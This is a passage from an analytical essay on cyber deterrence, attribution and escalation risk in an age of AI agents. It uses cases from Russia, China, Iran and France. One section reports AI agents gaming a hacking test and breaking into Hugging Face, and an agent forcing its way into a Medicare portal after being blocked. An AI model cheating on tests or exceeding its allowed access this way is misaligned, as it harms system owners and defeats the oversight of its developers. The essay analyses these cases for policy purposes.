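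It remains disputed whether the code was there, whether officials planned the disclosure, and how much the president knew. We can't tell whether the disclosure deterred anything. The SolarWinds operation came to light the following year, but that was espionage, which a threat against Russia's grid may not have been meant to deter. If Russia has left the American grid alone since, it may never have wanted to attack it.

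### Geneva, December 2024

Five and a half years later, American officials had to interpret a hint about their own infrastructure. The United States had by then objected to Volt Typhoon several times. In April 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken told China's foreign minister that holding civilian infrastructure at risk was dangerous, escalatory and unacceptable, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says*. President Biden also raised the issue with Xi Jinping that month. China denied any connection with the hackers.

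About a dozen officials from the two countries then met in Geneva for half a day in December. The *Wall Street Journal* described the meeting the following April in *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025), relying on unnamed current and former American officials. The Americans spoke first about the hacks, saying that China didn't seem to understand how dangerous it was to establish access to civilian infrastructure, or how far the United States would regard this as an act of war. They also expressed doubt that China's leaders, including Xi, fully knew what the hackers were doing. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan.

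Neither Wang nor his colleagues said China was responsible. A former American official called the remarks indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but said most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the *Journal* that a Chinese official would probably not acknowledge the intrusions, even in private, unless instructed to by the country's top leaders.

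*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the account "complete disinformation". The ministry says China had rejected the accusations on various occasions. It says China had also told the Americans that it opposed their use of cyber issues to interfere in its internal affairs, and that any attempt to use Taiwan to contain China would fail. In both governments' versions, Chinese officials discussed the hacking accusations and Taiwan with the Americans, but the governments disagree about whether Wang presented one as the reason for the other. A careless sentence or an interpreter's choice of words could produce that difference.

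The American reading is still more plausible, since most of the delegation heard the same thing and it matched what their agencies had already found in the networks. But the evidence comes only from the American side, and people who believed Volt Typhoon was preparation for a war over Taiwan were likely to interpret what they heard as confirmation.

The remark worked better as a threat than the hidden code in Russia. The listeners knew who was speaking and which dispute he had in mind, and they took him to mean that the United States should stay out of a war over Taiwan. Because China denied everything in public, the remark committed no one to follow through, and it revealed little because the Americans had already exposed the access. The threat was credible because American investigators had spent a year saying publicly that the access was real. Wang apparently didn't say what China would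 do with the access, or whether it would withdraw if American policy changed.

The Americans were sending a signal too. They largely set aside Salt Typhoon, which they saw as ordinary spying of a kind they also do, and concentrated on the access to infrastructure. This communicated a fairly clear threshold, but their own government later blurred it. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that the Trump administration's cyber strategy put shaping adversaries' behaviour first but didn't name China as a priority threat. President Trump added to the doubt after the Beijing summit with remarks that seemed to equate the two countries' hacking. A Chinese official comparing all this with the warning in Geneva would have reason to wonder whether the threshold still applied.

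### What AI does to a deliberate message

In both cases officials at least knew which intrusions they were arguing about. In an earlier example, ministers learned of 100 intrusions a year instead of five. If a rival plants one of them as a warning, a minister who sees only five may well ask what is odd about it, but when there are 100, a technician will probably remove it with the rest. A defensive AI agent might delete the warning before anyone reads it.

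AI also makes the choice of target less informative. Neuman and Poznansky's proposal relies on leaders choosing which flaw to reveal, so that the rival can judge how much they care. But an AI agent may have reached a waterworks without anybody choosing it, and a minister who sees a deliberate threat there would be mistaken. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) add in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that states haven't made their red lines on AI clear. All three work or have worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. They base their argument on deterrence theory and don't test it on cases.

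Faster repairs shorten the life of a threat. Suppose defenders are equally likely to close a route into the grid on any day, and routes last *L* days on average. The chance that a given route still works *t* days after the threat is:

*e^(−t ÷ L)*

If routes last 180 days on average, close to Nakasone's six months, a state that makes a threat today has a 61 per cent chance of still being able to carry it out in 90 days. If defensive AI cuts the average to 30 days, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Rivals will know this and take the threat less seriously. The effect should be strongest for well-run targets such as defence ministries. A threat against a small water company that takes a year to install an update remains usable for much longer.

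Cheap access is also a weaker sign of resolve. When breaking into a hardened network took a skilled team many months, a rival that found the intruder could infer that someone senior badly wanted the access. Now that AI agents can do some of this work for as little as it cost in AISI's test, even a government that is only curious would pay for it.

Working out how to break a particular machine hasn't become easy in the same way. A rival could therefore show resolve by revealing that it knows exactly which settings would wreck one of the power company's turbines, because a state that was only curious probably wouldn't have done that work. The revelation would also frighten the minister more than a stolen password would, and might push the government towards acting first.

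### Where AI could make signalling easier

A state that reveals its access to a network may still keep it if it has other ways in. Lin (2019) made this argument in *U.S. Cyber Infiltration of the Russian Electric Grid*, after the *Times* story. He argued that American officials would have been foolish to let a newspaper mention their access to the Russian grid if they had only one route in. Since they didn't object, they presumably had several. His inference assumes that the officials had thought it through, which is less certain given the confusion around the president, but his broader point that complex software has many flaws is sound.

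AI agents strengthen Lin's argument by finding new routes cheaply. In the pessimistic case above, each route has a 5 per cent chance of lasting 90 days, so a state with 10 independent routes has a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives, and a state with 50 has a 92 per cent chance. The state with 50 could give one up as a warning while barely reducing that chance. This works only if the routes are independent, because a single update would close all 50 if they relied on the same flaw.

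Green and Long's two conditions therefore favour opposite choices. AI makes access easier to duplicate, which favours revealing it, but it also helps the rival respond, which favours keeping it secret. Which effect matters more probably depends on the target. A state would do better to conceal its access to an office network that updates itself overnight, but it has less to lose by revealing access to machinery that the owners can't easily replace. However, if AI makes it easy to find another flaw, the sender gives up little by revealing one, so the rival learns that the threat is real but not that the sender would carry it out.

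A state can also signal by holding back. Lonergan (2022) describes the strategist Michael Fischerkeller's argument that rivals in constant contact online develop a shared understanding of what is acceptable, more through actions than words. Neuman and Poznansky similarly note that a state could tell a rival about a flaw, without attaching a threat, as a gesture of good faith.

A rival's restraint works as a signal only if defenders can see it, and AI may help by increasing the number of intrusions. If defenders normally catch one of the rival's intrusions every few months, they can learn nothing from a quiet month. If they normally catch 40 a month and the number falls to two just after the two countries' leaders have spoken, someone has probably ordered the reduction. Defenders would still have to rule out that the rival had become better at hiding, and intrusions by criminals using the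 same tools would keep the monthly total up. A fall would be most convincing if the rival had promised it beforehand and left one category of target alone, such as power stations, while continuing its ordinary spying.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make an attacker suffer afterwards. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack won't work. Lonergan (2021), in *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace*, argues that ideas of punishment borrowed from nuclear strategy fit hacking badly and that denial is the better approach. (Erica Lonergan is the Borghard of the 2019 article, writing under her married name.)

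Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *B* the benefit, *c* the cost of trying, *r* the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and *P* the harm this would do. An attack is worthwhile when:

*s × B > c + r × P*

In an invented example, *s* is 30 per cent, *B* is 100, *c* is 10, *r* is 50 per cent and *P* is 60. The attacker expects to gain 30 and lose 40, so it holds off. If AI makes attacks easier to attempt, cutting *c* to 1, and makes attackers harder to identify, cutting *r* to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 19. That is below the expected gain, so the attack looks worthwhile. If the defenders' own AI then cuts *s*, the chance of success, to 10 per cent, the expected gain falls to 10 and the attacker holds off again.

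These problems affect deterrence by punishment more than deterrence by denial, at least when the threatened punishment is itself a cyber operation. The rival has to believe in access that it can't see and that may be gone next month. Denial depends much less on belief, because attackers find out how good the defences are when they fail to get through them. A defender can also advertise its monitoring and backup controls without explaining how to defeat them.

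Governments can threaten sanctions or missile strikes in response to a hack that causes a blackout. These threats don't depend on hidden code, so patching doesn't weaken them. Rovner's view that threats can deter major attacks on infrastructure rests on responses of this size. AI leaves this kind of deterrence mostly intact for the worst attacks, but the deterrence helps least against spying and quiet preparation, where such threats aren't credible.

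Denial has its own weakness, which is that it may not stop spies from trying. If an attempt costs 1, success is worth 100 and there is no punishment to fear, a spy will keep trying unless the chance of success falls below 1 per cent. Good defences can therefore make an attack on the grid look pointless and still leave the minister with many failed intrusions to interpret. The utilities least able to defend themselves would have to rely on the threat of punishment, which does little to deter an attacker who expects that nobody will be able to prove who did it. Generous and colleagues fear that AI may let attackers expect this.

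## Who did it, and did anyone order it?

A government that wants to punish an attacker, or ask one to stop, has to know whom to address. People usually ask only "who did it?", but attribution has to answer four questions. For the intrusion at the power company, they are:

1. Which machine sent the intruder's commands?
2. Which person or group was operating that machine?
3. Which government, if any, was behind the operator?
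4. Did that government intend this particular intrusion?

Each question needs its own evidence. Engineers may trace the commands to a rented server within a day and still have no idea who rented it. Suppose the minister's analysts are 95 per cent sure of the machine. If they are right about that, they are 90 per cent sure of the operator. If they are right about the operator, they are 85 per cent sure of the government, and then 70 per cent sure that its leaders wanted this done. These figures are invented, but the chance that the whole chain holds is:

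*0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.70 ≈ 51 per cent*

Analysts who are fairly confident at every step can therefore have little better than even odds on the answer the minister most needs.

If a government's spies intercept the order to break in, the government has little need to trace the server the hackers used. Intercepted messages and informants' reports are the best evidence of intention, but governments rarely publish them because that would expose the source.

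### How France blamed Iran

France published an unusually detailed attribution after the sabotage of supermarket refrigerators there in October 2026. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) sets out the findings of the country's cyber and intelligence agencies. On the night of 11 October, hackers changed the defrosting settings at about 700 sites, and at least 15 fires broke out. They also reached equipment at small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

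The Paris prosecutor cited internet addresses that led to devices in Iran, according to Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026). The agencies named Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, as the operator. In the same period, somebody had used the attackers' servers to scout industrial equipment with methods the unit had used since April. The hackers also used FOFA, a tool the unit favours for finding devices exposed to the internet, and investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' systems. A propaganda outlet tied to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October.

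The servers are the strongest clue, because an impostor would have needed to use the same ones at about the same time. The other clues are weaker, since anyone can use FOFA, a propaganda outlet can promote somebody else's attack, and a forger would think to leave some Farsi. But the unit had also claimed a campaign that spring that hit refrigeration equipment in Israel, and Microsoft had privately linked Iran to the French attack at least two weeks before France did, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. Together, this evidence makes a persuasive case that Shahid Kaveh carried out the attack.

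CERT-FR also says the Revolutionary Guards ordered the attack, but the published evidence concerns the unit and its methods and does not include an order. French intelligence may have one and be keeping it secret. WBJB's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless and malicious".

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the actions of its own military and security services even when they exceed their orders. France could therefore summon the Iranian ambassador and seek European sanctions without showing that Iran's top leaders had approved the attack. But a minister who wants to know whether more attacks are coming still needs to find out whether those leaders approved it.

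France took 28 days to accuse Iran publicly, more than twice the 12 days allowed for attribution in the earlier example of a warning interval. Microsoft seems to have needed no more than about half that time. Politics presumably explains some of the difference, since a company can share a suspicion privately while a government has to be ready to defend it. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives ciblant la France menées par des acteurs iraniens* (2026) links to a declaration that the foreign ministry issued separately from the agencies' technical report.

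### Habits that anyone can copy

Investigators often recognise hackers by their choice of tools, their working hours and the language of their notes. AI agents leave fewer of these traces. They can work around the clock, so activity during office hours in Beijing or Moscow becomes a poorer guide to where the operator is. They write fluently in most major languages. Many operators also now use the same freely available programs, as ARTEX showed.

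Hackers faked such clues before they had AI. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged officers of Russia's GRU with the attack. That forgery took skill, but an AI agent given the many public reports on a hacking group could probably make the group's habits easier to imitate. None of the AI campaigns described so far is publicly known to have involved this, so it remains a forecast.

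Even occasional imitation would make attackers' habits much less useful as evidence of who carried out an intrusion. Suppose a known group carries out 20 of every 100 intrusions of some kind, and a certain pattern of behaviour appears in 16 of those 20 and in 4 of the other 80. An investigator who sees the pattern should be 80 per cent sure that the group is responsible, because the group carried out 16 of the 20 intrusions that show it. If imitators raise the number among the other 80 from 4 to 16, the investigator should be only 50 per cent sure (16 of 32), even if the group behaves exactly as before.

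Knowing which model the attacker used may not help investigators either. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anybody with suitable computers can run it privately, and no company sees the instructions. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that these models are approaching the hacking ability of the leading commercial ones. A government that establishes that an AI agent broke into the power company may therefore have no supplier to ask who ran the agent.

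AI also speeds up investigations. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this took hours rather than the usual days. The analysis reconstructed the intruder's route and separated real damage from decoys, but it didn't identify the intruder. The company couldn't even tell whether the agent ran on a commercial or an open-weight model.

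### What AI companies can see

Hackers who use a commercial AI model leave evidence with its provider that they would not leave with a victim. The provider may hold their account details, payment records and the instructions they gave the model, and it can see several targets at once. A bank that detects an intrusion knows about one target, while Anthropic could see about 30 in the Chinese campaign covered by Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

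A careful intelligence service can deny providers this advantage by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Others can conceal their identity by using somebody else's account, and Axios notes that underground markets sell access to commercial models with their safeguards removed. Providers are therefore likely to catch careless or hurried operators more often than the most capable ones. Their reports are also less likely to persuade the accused state. Beijing has little reason to accept an American company's account of what Chinese officials ordered, particularly if the company withholds the details others would need to check it.

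Safeguards on commercial AI models can hinder an investigation. Hugging Face first tried to study the intrusion with leading commercial models, which refused to process the attack commands because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. A government investigating an intrusion during a crisis would lose time the same way if it hadn't prepared for such refusals.

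### Hackers for hire

Even a correctly identified operator may be a private company with several customers. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) announced that American authorities had seized the web domains of two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, on 26 August 2026. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and infected thousands of them automatically. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through those devices. Avcioglu's *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate* (2026) explains that the hackers could pick an infected device close to their target to make an attack seem to come from an ordinary local user.

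An investigator who traced such an attack to a machine would find that it belonged to a bystander. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI counted exploited devices in more than 130 countries, so in a crisis the bystander might well live in a third country with its own quarrel with the victim.

The Justice Department identified the operator as the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company and said the company's customers included China's Ministry of State Security and armed forces. An FBI affidavit described payments from the ministry. The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* lists intrusions at three Energy Department laboratories in September 2024 and a failed attempt on the Senate in March 2026. The Chinese embassy said it wasn't familiar with the specifics and accused the United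 States of using such cases to smear China.

Payments are good evidence of a link between a company and a government and are harder to fake than a few words of Farsi, but they don't show that the ministry ordered each intrusion. A contractor might exceed its instructions, or break in first and look for a buyer afterwards. In either case, a Chinese official could truthfully say that nobody in government had ordered the intrusion. The 2001 articles attribute a private group's conduct to a state if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and payment for a general service may not prove either.

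The list of customers also makes the purpose harder to judge. A civilian intelligence service mostly wants secrets, while an army may want to switch something off in a war. If the engineers at the power company found QTRouter traffic, they couldn't tell from it which customer was interested in the grid.

This problem is older than AI agents. The Americans traced the activity of the QScan and QTRouter hacking platforms back to at least 2018. Paganini (2026) concludes in *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure* that state-backed hackers no longer need to build every part of an attack themselves, because they can share tools and rent the rest. Dakota Cary of SentinelOne told reporters that the number of Chinese companies offering such services had exploded over the past decade. AI agents should let smaller companies offer more of these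 services, since a contractor would need fewer skilled people.

### The second wave of freezer attacks

Three weeks after the French attack, on the night of 1 November 2026, somebody carried out a similar one across Europe, and freezers warmed up in Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands, Ireland, Estonia and other countries. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) adds that hackers tampered with cold storage at three sites of the French national blood service. Staff had to move some of the blood to other refrigerators.

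Iran was an obvious suspect after October, and Russia was another. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* noted that hackers linked to Russia had targeted similar systems earlier in the year. Estonia's interior minister, Igor Taro, blamed Russia for all of that autumn's attacks on Europe. Dan Cimpean, head of Romania's cyber security directorate, called the freezer attacks semi-amateurish and doubted that any state was involved, according to Dagens PS's *Cyberangrepp mot Coop och Ica var bara en av 16 attacker*.

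The technical evidence doesn't establish who carried out the attack. Lupovis, a security company, recorded 91 different actors searching for the same make of refrigeration controller in the ten days before it. Some of the traffic appeared to come from hosting services that Russian groups have used, but the company's chief executive said this didn't prove Russian responsibility. Searches peaked on 26 October, two weeks after the French attack was in the news. By then anybody could have known that the method worked, and many of the controllers still had their factory passwords.

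The likeness between the two waves is therefore weaker evidence against Iran than it first appears. The French agencies' findings cover only October. *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (Irish Times, 2026) reported on 25 November that nobody had yet blamed any group for the November attacks in ten other countries. Dagens PS reports that nobody had claimed the November attacks after nearly three weeks, but DomainTools discusses claims by NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacking group.

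A claim of responsibility from a pro-Russian group doesn't show that the Russian government was involved, though governments sometimes conclude that it was. According to CERT-EU, Denmark's military intelligence service accused Russia in December 2025 of being behind attacks by two such groups, one of them NoName057(16). The other had attacked a Danish water utility in 2024, so the accusation came a year or more later.

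The freezers were one of 16 incidents that DigitalEurope, a technology industry association, counted in Europe between 18 October and 18 November. Eleven were cyberattacks and the rest were physical, such as drones that closed Moldova's airspace. Governments or researchers had named a culprit in three incidents, and investigators suspected someone they wouldn't name in two more. Attackers claimed responsibility for four, and the other seven had no known culprit. Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026) suggests that this ambiguity may be the attackers' strongest weapon. It protects them from punishment, but it also prevents them from using the attacks to demand anything in particular, because the victims don't know whose demand to meet.

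### Intrusions that nobody ordered

All these investigations assume that someone wanted the intrusion, but nobody wanted the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) traced it to its own models, which were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (2026). The company found no tampering with the models and data it offers the public. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace stolen passwords and keys, and reported the breach to law enforcement.

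When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. The intruder was still publicly unidentified on 20 July, when Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

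An earlier intrusion took much longer to surface. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the portal blocked its requests for some information. It read aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". But the government also called the breach unacceptable.

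The government's own systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs, and told the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The company said it had spent the weeks since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It sent its email to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites documents tabled in parliament showing that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

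Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern", and that investigators would also examine why the government hadn't detected the breach.

### What a rival would have concluded

Australia, an American ally, accepted that the breach was unintended. Suppose Chinese officials had instead found the agent in their own health ministry in June. Their investigators would have seen an intruder that was refused access, forced its way in, listed the server's files, then created a small file and read it back. That last step looks like someone checking whether they could leave an implant. Tracing the activity to its source would have led the investigators to a leading American AI company that also works for the US Defense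 Department.

They would probably have called it American espionage, carried out by a contractor. American officials reasoned similarly about the company in Nanjing, although they had evidence that the Chinese government was paying it specifically to hack. A Chinese official who knew only that OpenAI receives American government money would have a weaker case, but might not think so.

An honest denial wouldn't have helped much. If Chinese officials had asked Washington about it in June, American officials would have checked with their agencies and said the United States had nothing to do with it. OpenAI couldn't have corrected them, because it didn't yet know. When the company discovered the truth in August, the new explanation would have sounded like a cover story for a lie.

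Suppose the Chinese officials initially put the chance that nobody had ordered the intrusion at 5 per cent. A government that had ordered it would also blame a runaway agent, so that explanation alone should not change their estimate. If OpenAI handed over logs five times as likely to exist after a real accident as after a cover-up, the estimate would rise to 21 per cent, and they would still think it much more likely that somebody had given an order.

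Outside investigators can provide better evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, while two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. But that report appeared on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI took responsibility, and all three organisations are American. In a fast-moving crisis, a rival state would be unlikely to wait that long for experts it didn't choose.

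The misunderstanding might have done little harm, because governments expect to be spied on and a portal of health statistics is hardly worth a confrontation. It would have mattered far more if the agent had entered a power company's control network or a military system. As such accidents become better known, officials should start with an estimate higher than 5 per cent. Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed cases of their own agents accessing outside systems. This publicity also makes an accident a more believable excuse for a government that did order an intrusion.

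### Outages with no attacker

Sometimes there is no intruder. In November 2026, with the freezer attacks still in the news, many people suspected a cyberattack after several outages in the United States. The outages turned out to be unrelated and caused by technical faults.

Several failures close together look like the work of one attacker, but chance produces such clusters more often than people expect. Suppose a large country has 60 serious outages a year, all from ordinary faults that occur independently. That makes an average of *λ* = 60 ÷ 52, or about 1.15 a week. The chance of three or more in any given week is:

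*1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ² ÷ 2) ≈ 11 per cent*

The country would therefore have nearly six such weeks a year even if nobody attacked it. Accidental clusters should be more common than that, because real faults aren't fully independent. A heatwave or a bad software update can break many systems at once. Ministers will notice these clusters most when they already expect an attack.

Officials can suspect an attack well before they can rule one out. In August 2026, refrigerators and freezers in shops on American military bases warmed up overnight, much as others later did in France, and food spoiled. American officials suspected Iran, according to WBJB. By 10 November the Pentagon still hadn't said whether a cyberattack was the cause.

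## How an intrusion could lead to escalation nobody wanted

A freezer failure wrongly blamed on a rival might lead to a protest or sanctions. For a war to start, somebody would have to misread an intrusion, believe that waiting was dangerous, and act before the mistake was discovered.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A government escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses a threshold, either to gain an advantage or to warn that worse will follow. For example, it might shut down a rival's ports with malicious code to stop troops from sailing.

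Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as crossing a threshold. In late 1950, American-led forces advanced through North Korea without expecting China to enter the war, but Chinese leaders found the advance intolerable and sent in their army. In a cyber operation, hackers might copy a navy's orders from a satellite network without knowing that the network also carries nuclear orders.

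Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the next night, which helped bring on the Blitz. An AI agent could cause a similar accident if it broke into a rival's military network during a test, much as OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal.

Threats can deter a government that is considering escalation, but they don't help if its leaders can't see that their next step is dangerous. Those leaders need to know which systems their rival most fears losing, which the rival may not want to tell them. Preventing accidents requires better engineering and clearer orders. These remedies can conflict, because forces ready to hit back within minutes may deter an attack but make accidents more likely.

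Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they did not want. His example was a war in Europe in which NATO attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic. Even if NATO wanted only to win the conventional war, Soviet leaders would have seen themselves losing the means to detect a nuclear attack and respond to it, and might have been tempted to use their nuclear weapons while they still could. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, argued that conventional fighting naturally creates such pressures, even if nobody blunders and no leader wants nuclear war.

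*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, points out, however, that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have begun without leaders' authorisation. This is a good reason to doubt accounts in which a war starts without anyone deciding to start it. It is a weaker objection to Posen's scenario, in which leaders authorise every step and misjudge only how the other side will see them.

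### Four routes from an intrusion to a wider conflict

**Spying mistaken for preparation.** A state's hackers enter a network to read what is there. The defenders find them and conclude that they are preparing sabotage. Besides removing the hackers, the defenders might put forces on alert or break into the rival's networks in return.

A state may misjudge the purpose of an intrusion and not have the evidence to correct its mistake in time. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that working out what malware can do may take longer than leaders have in a crisis. Even if engineers establish that the code can only copy files, the intruder could send more harmful code through the same security hole until the engineers find and close it.

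James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, wants to prevent this mistake before the intrusion begins. Hackers and their commanders are generally not trained to judge how threatening an operation would look if the other side discovered it. Acton therefore wants senior officials to decide whether to proceed, and analysts who understand the rival's leaders to take part in the decision. He thinks the president should decide on any intrusion into another country's nuclear systems, and that planners should offer at least one option that leaves those systems alone.

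**Defenders could mistake preparation for an attack under way.** The intruder is preparing sabotage but has no orders yet to carry it out. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* examined this danger for a crisis between the United States and China.

Coincidence alone may cause the mistake. If a system breaks down while engineers are hunting for an intruder, they will naturally connect the two. Acton adds that operators who would otherwise be blamed for the failure have a particular reason to suspect hackers.

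A breakdown should alarm leaders less if the system often breaks down anyway. Suppose they have found an intruder in a satellite link and think there is a 10 per cent chance that an attack is under way. The link then fails for ten minutes. Assume that such a failure happens on half of the days with an attack, and that ordinary faults cause one on 2 per cent of other days. In 1,000 days like this one, attacks would account for 50 failures and faults for 18, so the chance of an attack rises to 74 per cent. If the equipment is old and faults occur on 20 per cent of days, they would account for 180 failures, and the chance rises only to 22 per cent.

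Leaders need to see the maintenance records when they meet. A working backup also helps, because leaders who can still send orders another way can more safely wait for the engineers.

**An attack can spread beyond its target.** Here the attacker makes the first mistake, by wrongly assuming it knows how the target connects to other systems. Unlike the damage from a bomb, which is limited by geography, malicious code can spread wherever the network reaches, including through connections the attacker may not know about. NotPetya, the destructive Russian malware released against Ukraine in 2017, also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

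Rehearsal is difficult too. Acton points out that a test on the real target could reveal the code, and that a simulation is only as accurate as the intelligence used to build it.

Code that spreads leads to escalation only if the victim thinks the attacker meant it to spread. Attackers can reduce the risk by writing code that runs only on particular machines or that they can switch off remotely, and defenders can keep sensitive networks separate. AI agents are harder to limit to particular machines, because they look for another way in when one fails. But unlike ordinary malware, an agent can make sense of the files around it. An agent told to stop at any sign of nuclear traffic might notice a connection missing from its operators' map and stop, although nobody should rely on that.

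Software can respond to an intrusion in seconds, while leaders need hours to meet and hear from their experts. That delay does no harm if the software only blocks a login or disconnects a computer. It becomes dangerous when the software can also act in somebody else's network, because it could strike back before leaders have judged the intrusion.

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that the United States, in its March 2026 cyber strategy, promises AI agents that will "securely scale network defense and disruption". Disruption goes further than defence, but this does not necessarily mean that agents would strike back without a person's approval.

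In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe a more extreme possibility, a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate without human input if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. They think it would appeal most to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. They also expect states to feel pressure to deploy such agents before testing them fully, though they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one. A cyber dead hand could retaliate by mistake, since a damaged undersea cable can also cut a country off from the internet.

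The best safeguard is to let software block access within its own network but require a named person to approve any action outside it. According to War on the Rocks, accidents are especially likely to escalate when states see an advantage in moving first and worry more about doing too little than too much. Governments most need the approval rule under those conditions, but they will also be most tempted to drop it then, because waiting for a person looks riskiest.

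### When the same systems serve conventional and nuclear forces

All four routes are more dangerous if the intruder is in a system that a country needs for its nuclear weapons. Such systems often have other uses too. When conventional and nuclear forces rely on the same systems, which is called entanglement, an operation against one force also affects the other.

American early-warning satellites detect missile launches, so they would warn of a nuclear attack, but they also help to defend against conventional missiles. Russian radars watch for a nuclear attack and track objects in space. Weapons can also combine nuclear and conventional roles, as *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) points out. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an enemy trying to destroy conventional missiles could hit nuclear ones.

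Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, drew attention to non-nuclear weapons that can threaten such systems in space or far from the fighting. A year later, Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gave four reasons why the problem was growing:

- Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber weapons, had become better at threatening sensors and communications.
- The United States, and probably Russia and China, relied more on systems with both uses.
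- Cost-cutting after the Cold War had left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups.
- All three countries were planning for conventional wars in which they would attack the other side's sensors and communications.

Governments also have peaceful reasons to break into these systems. Each nuclear power wants to know whether a rival is preparing to use its nuclear weapons, especially in a crisis. A photographic satellite in low orbit can see a missile base only while passing over it, but a hacker inside the right network might be able to watch all the time.

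The rival that discovers this hacker may fear a disarming strike, which is an attempt to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A hacker in the communications network could steal the locations of mobile missiles, interfere with messages to delay the orders to launch them, and steal targeting data to help the attacker shoot down any that survived the strike. Acton doubts that hacking could permanently shut down a country's nuclear forces, but he thinks a "pause button" might be possible, which would give the attacker's missiles more time to reach their targets.

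The discovery itself is also alarming, because a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear communications knows that some of its defences have failed. By contrast, when a government hides its missiles under camouflage, it usually can't tell whether it has fooled the enemy's satellites, so it can go on believing that it has.

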